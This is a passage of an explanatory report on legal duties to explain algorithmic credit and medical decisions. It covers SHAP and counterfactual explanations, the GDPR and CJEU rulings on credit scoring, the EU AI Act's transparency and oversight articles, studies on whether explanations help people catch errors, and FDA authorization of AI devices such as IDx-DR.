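A counterfactual also does not necessarily meet the duty to state the principal reasons. If an applicant has six missed payments and a slightly high card balance, the counterfactual might cite only the balance, because clearing it is the easiest way to gain approval. The missed payments may still account for most of the risk.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 paper that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Slack and colleagues summarize her as arguing that post-hoc explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model and that they present correlations rather than the original computation. An explanation that matches the model's decision for 95 per cent of applicants is still wrong for one in 20. Rudin also rejects the assumption that interpretable models are necessarily less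 accurate.

An additive model, in which each factor contributes separately to the score, removes much of the ambiguity. The order in which factors are switched no longer matters, so SHAP gives, for each factor, the difference between the applicant's contribution and the reference person's. The choice of reference group still matters, as it does for a scorecard. A monotonicity constraint removes less of the ambiguity because it still allows interactions, as in the model with low income and short history, which already satisfies the constraint.

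The cost is that an additive model can miss real interactions. If equal numbers of people fall into the four possible groups in that example, the additive model that fits best gives these estimates:

| Applicant | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 2.5% |
| One problem | 10% | 17.5% |
| Both problems | 40% | 32.5% |

A lender that refuses everyone above 15 per cent would turn away applicants with one problem, who are no riskier than those with none. The developers could recover all of the lost accuracy by adding a factor to the model for having both problems at once, and the lender could then name the combination in its refusal letters.

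They can do this only if they know which interactions matter, so the loss of accuracy depends on the data. Krishna and colleagues observe that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate. But on the medical dataset Bordt and colleagues used, the linear model performed about as well as the random forest. Results from small public datasets are a weak guide for a lender with hundreds of factors and millions of borrowers. Blattner and colleagues included a monotonicity-constrained model in their trial but did not assess the value of interpretable models in their own right. A lender can measure the loss by training both kinds of model on the same loans and comparing them on later loans.

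### Which duties an attribution can meet

A lender can probably meet the duty to name the principal reasons for a refusal by using a carefully tested attribution. The lender should use a method that credits only factors the model uses, fix the reference group in advance and check the results against the model. Running SHAP with its default settings is not enough, because some commercial and open-source tools did no better than chance.

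Attribution is much less suited for advising people on how to obtain credit. US law does not require lenders to give such advice, and a lender that wants to give it should first run the proposed change through the model.

A SHAP or LIME explanation also cannot show that a lender obeys the ban on discrimination. A model can be designed to keep its use of gender out of the explanation, and even without such concealment it can disadvantage a group through factors that look neutral. Some tools in the FinRegLab trial identified the factors behind much of the disparity between groups. But dropping the few factors that companies singled out did little for fairness and made the models significantly less accurate. Automated searches for a fairer model worked better.

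Attributions can give bank supervisors part of the evidence that a model is conceptually sound. If a model relies heavily on a strange factor, a validator can see this and ask why. The answer has to come from loan records and knowledge of borrowers, because an attribution shows how the model uses a factor but not whether the factor still predicts default.

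## The right to an explanation of automated decisions in the EU

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. The European counterpart to this duty comes mainly from data protection law and depends on whether the decision was automated. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost any use of personal data, so its rules on automated decisions can help rejected job applicants as well as rejected borrowers. These rules bind the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the rules required an explanation.

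### The disputed text

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

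Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to tell people about automated decisions of this kind when collecting data from them or obtaining it elsewhere. People can also request this information under Article 15. In each case, controllers must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the expected consequences.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, but in none of these articles. The recital lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duty by itself.

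In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR did not give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. They noted that legislators had kept this right out of the binding text. They also argued that the "meaningful information" required by Articles 13 and 14 could only describe the system in general, because controllers had to provide it before making any decision. They read Article 15 the same way because it used the same words. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it, for example to contest a decision. Dirutigliano and Baldini's *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still described the right's existence under the GDPR as contested.

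### When a credit score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other companies. SCHUFA did not grant or refuse loans itself, so it was unclear whether it made decisions.

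The court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract, as quoted by Michalsons. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the German site Netzpolitik, describes how banks referred rejected customers to SCHUFA, which replied that the decision was the bank's. The ruling ended this long-running evasion, because the agency that has the model can now owe the explanation.

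The judges left the referring German court to decide whether national law authorized this kind of scoring. They also did not determine how much information counts as meaningful, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out.

### A refused phone contract

The CJEU answered the second question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator refused to give or extend the contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that finding, it sent her a score that indicated very good credit and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

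In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. The authority enforcing the decision accepted that the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided no further information. CK went back to court, where an expert proposed that she receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check its answer.

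The CJEU instead held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result in their case. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, even if the operation is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how the controller reached the result.

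The judges held that sending the algorithm isn't enough, because neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. They reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision, which is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. CK would have struggled to contest her refusal if she couldn't understand the formula behind it.

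The CJEU suggested a counterfactual explanation instead. The Austrian court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The CJEU did not make this compulsory or rule out other forms of explanation. The agency also had to explain why the score it had sent her differed from the result that led to the refusal.

Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that trade secrets prevented it from disclosing more. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion. A controller that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can let the company withhold some details, but the person must still receive some information.

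This procedure also helps when an explanation is understandable but wrong, as the first answer CK received apparently was. An authority with access to the protected material can compare the explanation with the model, which CK could not do. But this protection is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling.

### One answer that would probably pass and two that would fail

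Suppose that a phone company automatically refuses anyone with a credit score below 50. The agency that supplies the scores uses several hundred boosted trees, and they give an applicant 42. The agency reruns the model with some of her data changed. All the figures are invented:

| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | Refused |
| No unpaid bill | 56 | Accepted |
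| Two years at her address instead of five months | 47 | Refused |
| No recent credit enquiries | 45 | Refused |
| Two years at her address and no recent credit enquiries | 52 | Accepted |

The agency could write to her that it had given her personal data equal weight. This answer would fail, much as Dun & Bradstreet's did, because she would not learn which data the agency had used or how they produced a score of 42. It would also be inaccurate, since boosted trees do not weight their inputs equally.

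Sending her every tree and threshold would also fail. The file would be accurate and complete, but she would have to be a programmer to learn anything from it.

The following letter would probably pass:

> You scored 42, and the phone company automatically refuses anyone below 50. Our model used four facts about you: your age (24), your five months at your current address, three credit enquiries since June, and an unpaid bill of €180 from March. The bill lowered your score most. Without it, you would have scored 56 and received the contract. Two years at your address would have raised your score only to 47. If the bill is not yours, or you have paid it, you can tell us and a member of staff will review the decision.

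The applicant now knows which data the agency used, what mattered most and what she can dispute. A US lender would only have to name the factors.

She still cannot check that she would have scored 56 without the bill. The agency also chose which changes to mention, and it left out that a longer stay at her address and fewer enquiries would together have been enough. A regulator could reasonably want that included, but the CJEU did not specify how many counterfactuals a person should get. If the agency had taken the figures from a different model, the letter would be just as readable but would not meet the legal requirement, because it would not describe the procedure actually applied.

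### How national courts have applied the rulings

In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases in which people had asked the credit agency SCHUFA to disclose how it calculated their scores. An appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose details including how it weighted the most important criteria. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, the federal judges overturned this order because the appeal court had not established that a score had decisively influenced anyone's contract. People cannot demand this explanation merely because they are curious about their score.

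Deutschlandfunk's *Kreditauskunft* (2026) reports that the burden of proof stays with the consumer, but the judges made it much lighter. If SCHUFA sent a score to a company and a refusal followed soon after, courts will presume that the score was decisive. The judges also considered the letters SCHUFA sent in 2023, which set out scores, rating bands and probabilities in a table and referred readers to its website. If the Dresden court finds that the plaintiffs had a right to an explanation, those letters would not satisfy it.

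The Netzpolitik commentary welcomes the presumption but objects that people can look into the scoring system only after it has harmed them. That is a fair criticism of the right as a means of public oversight, but the judges had a good textual reason for the limit, because the GDPR links the explanation to a decision with significant effects.

In March 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court accepted that a credit agency may withhold partial scores or components of its calculation if these would reveal methods protected as trade secrets, as Extrajournal's *CRIF verteidigt seine Auskünfte vor dem VwGH mit Baker McKenzie* (2026) reports. The article relies on a statement from CRIF, the agency in the case, so it may make the ruling look more favourable to the industry than it is. The letter above contains only total scores, so an agency could still write it while withholding every partial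 score.

That month the CJEU also ruled that controllers may refuse even a person's first access request if they can prove that it is abusive, according to Mondaq's *EuGH*. But a controller that wrongly refuses may have to pay damages.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier to use. One change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

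Governments seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22's structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop them. The Council, which represents the governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. That position would let organizations reject access requests made with "an abusive intention", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until its members settle their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

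### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right has an obvious gap. If a loan officer really weighs a model's score against other evidence, the decision is not solely automated and Article 15 may not require the bank to explain the logic. The AI Act covers such cases with a separate right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*:

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The person whose data the controller uses | A person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
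| Who must answer | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The deployer, which uses the system to make the decision |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Ones with such effects that are based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| What the answer must cover | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |

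Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, including credit scoring and recruitment. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

The newer right covers more decisions but may produce less detailed explanations. A bank could tell a loan applicant that a model scored the application as doubtful and that an officer then refused it because of unstable income. This describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision without revealing how the model produced the score, which the bank may not know if it bought the system from someone else.

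It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under the original Act, provisions without their own start date applied from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for Annex III systems. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*, which describes the proposal for that change, links the delay to Chapter III, which contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendment to it. Read on its own, Article 86 has therefore probably applied since August.

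A bank can argue that nobody can yet claim an explanation under Article 86, because no system is legally high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply. A borrower can reply that Annex III already identifies the systems. The bank seems to have the better argument, because Article 86 requires a system to be both high-risk and listed, and the postponed rules exempt some listed systems. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so the bank's argument is weaker for credit scores. Until a court rules, a cautious bank would prepare to answer requests for explanations.

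### Whether an opaque model can comply

None of these rights bars a model merely because it is opaque. Article 22 restricts automated decisions whether they come from a neural network or a simple scorecard. The agency in the phone example could explain its refusal by running the model five times, without tracing any of its trees.

A court could read "the procedure and principles actually applied" more strictly and ask why the unpaid bill lowered the applicant's score by 14 points. The CJEU's approval of counterfactuals makes this unlikely, since a counterfactual describes what the model would output given different data, not how it produces that output. In the terms used earlier, the CJEU required explainability rather than interpretability.

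Some models' decisions would still be hard to explain. Suppose a company uses a large language model to read each application, and the model refuses the same person in six runs out of ten. Removing the unpaid bill from the application and running the model once more would prove little, because the result might have changed anyway. The company would have to run both versions many times, and could then say only that the bill made a refusal more likely. If it could not show even that, it could not give a lawful explanation, and the CJEU has ruled that complexity does not excuse the failure to give one.

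The duty may also encourage companies to simplify their models. According to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*, SCHUFA introduced a score in March 2026 based on 12 criteria instead of about 250, with points that people can add up themselves. The article links the reform to transparency concerns that grew after the two CJEU rulings. Neither ruling required a simpler model. SCHUFA also faced public criticism and a new German provision on scoring, due to take effect that November. Even so, this is clearer evidence of a company replacing a hard-to-follow model under legal pressure than anything the CFPB produced in the United States.

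## Transparency duties for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The rights to an explanation help people only after a decision has gone against them. The AI Act also imposes duties on the company that builds a system, which apply before anyone uses it. If the intended use is on the Act's high-risk list, the company must design the system so that its customers can interpret the output. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

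None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. There are therefore no fines or court rulings to show what the duties mean in practice.

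Suppose a software company builds a credit scorer from boosted trees and sells it to banks. The company is the provider and each bank is a deployer. The system counts as high-risk even if a loan officer makes every final decision because, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification.

### The provider's file and who checks it

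Before selling the scorer, the company must write the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system optimizes for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The company must also describe its training data where relevant, include signed and dated test reports, and assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the output.

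A bank validator who evaluates conceptual soundness asks for much the same material. But describing the "general logic" requires little, since the company can explain that each tree corrects errors left by earlier ones without being able to explain any individual score. "Parameters" is ambiguous. It could mean the inputs, which the company can rank by importance, or every threshold in several hundred trees, which the company can list but which would tell readers little. Smaller firms can file simplified documentation, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms.

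The provider then has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of credit-scoring systems do this themselves, as do providers for every other use in Annex III except biometrics. Under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process matches the documentation. The annex does not require the people who do this to be independent of the developers, though American bank supervisors considered such independence essential to effective challenge.

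If no harmonized standard exists for a biometric system, or the provider hasn't fully applied one, an outside assessor called a notified body must examine the provider's quality system and documentation. A credit-scoring company assesses itself even without a standard, though the Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. A company could therefore describe its quarterly retraining once and then retrain without a new assessment each time. Self-assessment avoids the kind of delay that led Upstart to give up its no-action letter in the United States, but no outsider examines the model before banks start using it.

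### What Article 13 requires

The documentation is for the authorities. The bank receives a system and its instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* sets a separate duty for each.

The first paragraph is about design. The system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This duty has no exceptions, although "sufficiently" leaves plenty of room for argument. The other two paragraphs are about information. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and must cover a list of items, many of which have a qualifier:

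| What the instructions must contain | Qualifier |
|---|---|
| The provider's identity and contact details | None, but "where applicable" for its authorized representative |
| Intended purpose | None |
| Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them | None |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks | None |
| The system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "Where applicable" |
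| Performance for specific people or groups | "When appropriate" |
| Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the datasets | "When appropriate" |
| Information that enables deployers to interpret the output | "Where applicable" |
| Changes planned at the time of the first assessment | "If any" |
| Human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output | None |
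| Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | None |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs | "Where relevant" |

"Where applicable" appears three times, including twice in the items closest to explainability. A company whose scorer has no explanation feature can reasonably leave out the item on explaining output. Information on interpreting output seems harder to leave out, because the first paragraph requires every high-risk system to have interpretable output. Perhaps the legislators were thinking of systems whose output needs no commentary, such as a message that a document has expired. The qualifier limits what the instructions must contain, but the provider still has the design duty.

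The Act does not define "interpret", and the word could mean two different things. Suppose the scorer gives an applicant a 12 per cent risk of default. The instructions could tell the loan officer that 120 of 1,000 past applicants with similar scores defaulted, but that 200 of those applicants were self-employed and 40 of them defaulted, or 20 per cent. The officer would then know what the score means and when to distrust it, but not why this applicant scored 12 per cent rather than 5. If interpreting an output includes knowing why the system produced it, the company needs an explainable model or at least a post-hoc explanation that it can defend.

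### Does the model have to be explainable?

The wording of the design duty supports a demanding reading. A manual is not part of how a system is "designed and developed". If good instructions were enough, the first paragraph of Article 13 would also add almost nothing to the other two. Recital 72 states that high-risk systems should enable deployers to understand how they work. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council listed a lack of transparency among the risks inherent to AI that the high-risk requirements address.

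The rest of the first paragraph, however, suggests that not every system must be able to explain its output. It ties the degree of transparency to the provider's and deployer's obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III. The bank's main obligations there, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, are to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to competent people. An officer can do both without knowing why the model gave a particular score. The bank's duty to explain a decision to the applicant, Article 86, is in another chapter, so it does not affect how transparent the system must be. The legislators also would hardly have written "where applicable" next to the ability to explain output if every system had to have it.

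The drafting history also favours the less demanding reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal had nearly the same opening sentence as the final Article 13. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a much stronger version, which would have required providers to use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make the output interpretable. It would also have required users to know in general how the system worked, so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected. The negotiators left both provisions out of the final law, though some of the idea survives in recital 72. Legislators can drop a provision for many reasons, including a belief that it is redundant, so a court would not treat the omission as conclusive. But it makes it difficult to argue that Article 13 contains either duty.

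So a provider probably doesn't have to explain individual scores, but instructions alone can't make every design compliant. If the scorer displayed only the word "refer", with no probability or scale, the officer couldn't use a manual to work out how high the risk was. The company would have to change what the system displays, but it wouldn't have to make the trees understandable, because "interpret" in Article 13 refers to making sense of an output.

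### Missing standards and the delay

Technical standards were supposed to turn words like "sufficiently" into something a company could test. A harmonized standard provides a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and the standards were late. In the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement of the high-risk duties to delays in standards, guidance, and the setting up of national authorities. The law firm Cooley considers the missing standards the main reason for the new 2027 date.

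The Commission wanted to link the start date to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the duties will now apply whether or not the standards are ready. Companies therefore know when they must comply but may still be uncertain how to do so.

The first harmonized standard came out in late 2026. It covers quality management, and a company that follows it is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The company must still show separately that banks can interpret its system's output.

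The standards closest to that question are drafts in the prEN 18229 series. The part on logging went out for public comment in May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), and the part on human oversight was open for comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the part on transparency as terms, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Because that part covers uses as different as credit scoring and exam marking, it is unlikely to settle how much a loan officer has to understand.

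Outsiders have trouble following this work. DIN, the German standards body, charges at least €105.20 for the human oversight draft. In November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies work out whether their system is high-risk, but they do not yet fill the gap. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on how to comply will follow.

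Some systems may never have to meet the transparency duties. If the company sells its first copy of the scorer before December 2027, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. It is debatable whether retraining the trees on new loans counts as a significant change. If it does, a company could avoid the duties by not updating an opaque model, even as it goes out of date.

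### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

The Act's case for transparency depends heavily on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" for interpreting output, but this wording does not oblige a provider to build any.

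These transparency duties assume that people who understand more about a system will catch more of its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some saw all the model's coefficients, and others saw the same predictions without the coefficients.

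Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. Participants who saw the coefficients were also worse at correcting the model when it was badly wrong, apparently because the extra numbers overloaded them. These results weaken the case for having Article 13 require interpretable models, since a linear formula is about as interpretable as a model can be.

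Those participants were online workers with no stake in New York property, so professionals might do better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model or from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray influenced each prediction.

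| Model shown | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have shown clinicians that the models were biased. But the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that the clinicians lost, and the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is still possible, but a recovery of all 11 points is not.

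Plain-language explanations can make people rely more on a model's wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with the help of a language model. People relied on the model's answers more when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation was inconsistent, because both gave them something to check.

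Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a clearer benefit in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, which people could solve themselves. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

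Lending has cases of this kind. Suppose the scorer gives an applicant a 45 per cent risk of default because a credit bureau has put a namesake's unpaid debt on her file. The table of default rates in the instructions doesn't help, because most people with that score really are risky. But if the screen lists the debt as the main factor, the officer can ask her about it and quickly find the error. If the scorer instead underestimates the risk for self-employed people, the list of factors will look sensible for each of them, and the officer needs the default rates. Neither example comes from an experiment with loan officers, and results from studies using apartments, X-rays and mazes may not carry over to them. Still, the studies fairly consistently show that explanations help when people can easily check them against something they know, and otherwise mostly make people more confident.

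### What a provider of an opaque model could submit

The company with the boosted trees could put together a respectable file today. A regulator would have something to object to in every part of it:

| What the company could submit | Where a regulator could object |
|---|---|
| A description of boosted trees, the reasons for choosing them and a ranking of the inputs | The ranking describes the model on average and may hide odd behaviour, such as risk that rises with income |
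| Default rates at each score, overall and by group | The test loans may all come from good years, or some groups may be too small to measure |
| The main factors behind each score, from a post-hoc method | The company may not have checked that the factors match the model |
| An override button and a training course on automation bias | Nobody has shown that officers catch mistakes |
| A declaration that the system conforms | The company judged its own work, with no harmonized standard for transparency |

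The objection about overriding seems the most serious, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and an override button is weak evidence that they can. To answer it, the company could give 40 loan officers 100 old applications each, plant errors in 20 of the scores, and count how many errors they catch with and without the list of factors. If they catch 6 of the 20 without the list and 5 with it, the company should try a different screen. The Act does not explicitly require such a test, but the company has to assess its oversight measures for the technical documentation anyway, and a regulator could reasonably ask what that assessment was based on.

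A regulator will usually raise these objections after banks have started using the scorer, because the company does not need anyone's approval to sell it. The regulator can then order the company to fix the scorer or take it off the market. The Act also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

A bank that builds its credit scorer on a large language model would find the technical documentation much harder to write, and may have to write it itself. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) warns that an organization can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, even if it did no development. A bank that asks an off-the-shelf chatbot to score loan applications would then have to explain the system's general logic, design choices and assumptions to the authorities.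 It could describe its own prompts and tests, and how it used the chatbot, but it would depend on whatever documents the developer supplied to describe the model's design.

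## Medical devices authorized on performance evidence

An American hospital can use an opaque model to diagnose patients if the maker has shown that the model works well enough. The maker usually can't approve its own product, unlike the provider of a credit scorer under the AI Act. Software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most devices that carry more than a low risk.

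### Three routes to market

A device's route depends mainly on its risk and on whether a similar product is already on sale:

| Route | Devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market (the "predicate") | The device has the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences leave it as safe and effective |
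| De Novo | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device | General rules, plus any special ones the FDA writes for this kind of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | The device's own evidence, normally including clinical trials, gives that assurance |

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route. The maker of a machine-learning device typically runs it on scans or records not used for training, then compares the results with expert diagnoses or the predicate's performance. Once a device receives De Novo authorization, later makers can use it as their predicate.

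For every authorization route, the FDA expects documents on the software's design, hazards and testing. A reviewer can learn from them what kind of network the maker built, but not how the network turns a particular scan into a diagnosis. The FDA has to decide whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use, and results from patients are more direct evidence of that than an account of the network's computations would be.

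### Authorized devices and language models

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, about three-quarters of them in radiology (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). The oldest dates from 1995 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*).

Sources disagree about whether any authorized device uses a large language model. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none did as of September. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared its diabetes app, and described the app as the first medical software with "patient-facing large language models". The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the app was cleared in December 2025 as a drug dose calculator.

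The disagreement probably comes from how UpDoc works. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles only the conversation with patients, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the doctor. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" without mentioning a language model. The agency compared UpDoc with an earlier insulin program, accepted usability studies and software documents, and marked clinical studies as "not applicable". This clearance is therefore weak evidence that a language model can pass FDA review when it makes the medical decision itself.

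### The trial of IDx-DR

In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR through the De Novo route. The device screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA limited its use to adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to photographs from one camera model. The device recommends seeing an eye specialist if it detects more than mild disease, and another test in 12 months if it doesn't.

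*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018) describes the evidence. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that made the system, wrote it with colleagues. The trial enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent centre graded those images to establish who had diabetic retinopathy.

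The researchers set two main thresholds in advance. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, had to exceed 85 per cent. Specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears, had to exceed 82.5 per cent. For the 819 people with both a software result and a reference diagnosis, the results were:

| Software result | More than mild disease | No more than mild disease |
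|---|---|---|
| Referred | 173 | 65 |
| Cleared | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

These figures give a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent and a specificity of 89.5 per cent. The researchers had recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases, and correcting for this changed sensitivity to 87.2 per cent and specificity to 90.7 per cent. Both passed, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be below the required 85 per cent.

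A clinic can use these numbers to estimate how likely a referred patient is to have the disease, without knowing how the software works. If 100 of its 1,000 patients have the disease, IDx-DR should refer about 87 of them and miss 13. It should also refer about 84 of the other 900, so only about half of the patients it refers will have the disease.

IDx-DR was partly transparent because its designers gave it separate detectors for signs that eye specialists look for, such as small haemorrhages. The FDA's special rules for this kind of device require makers to describe the software's technical parameters and algorithms in full, but not to explain each result.

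### Why a narrow use makes a trial informative

The trial gives doctors a lot of information about IDx-DR's performance because the device makes only one kind of diagnosis, in one group of patients, using one camera. To measure its performance as precisely on 20 eye diseases, the company would need about 200 cases of each. Finding 200 cases of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 would require screening about 200,000 people.

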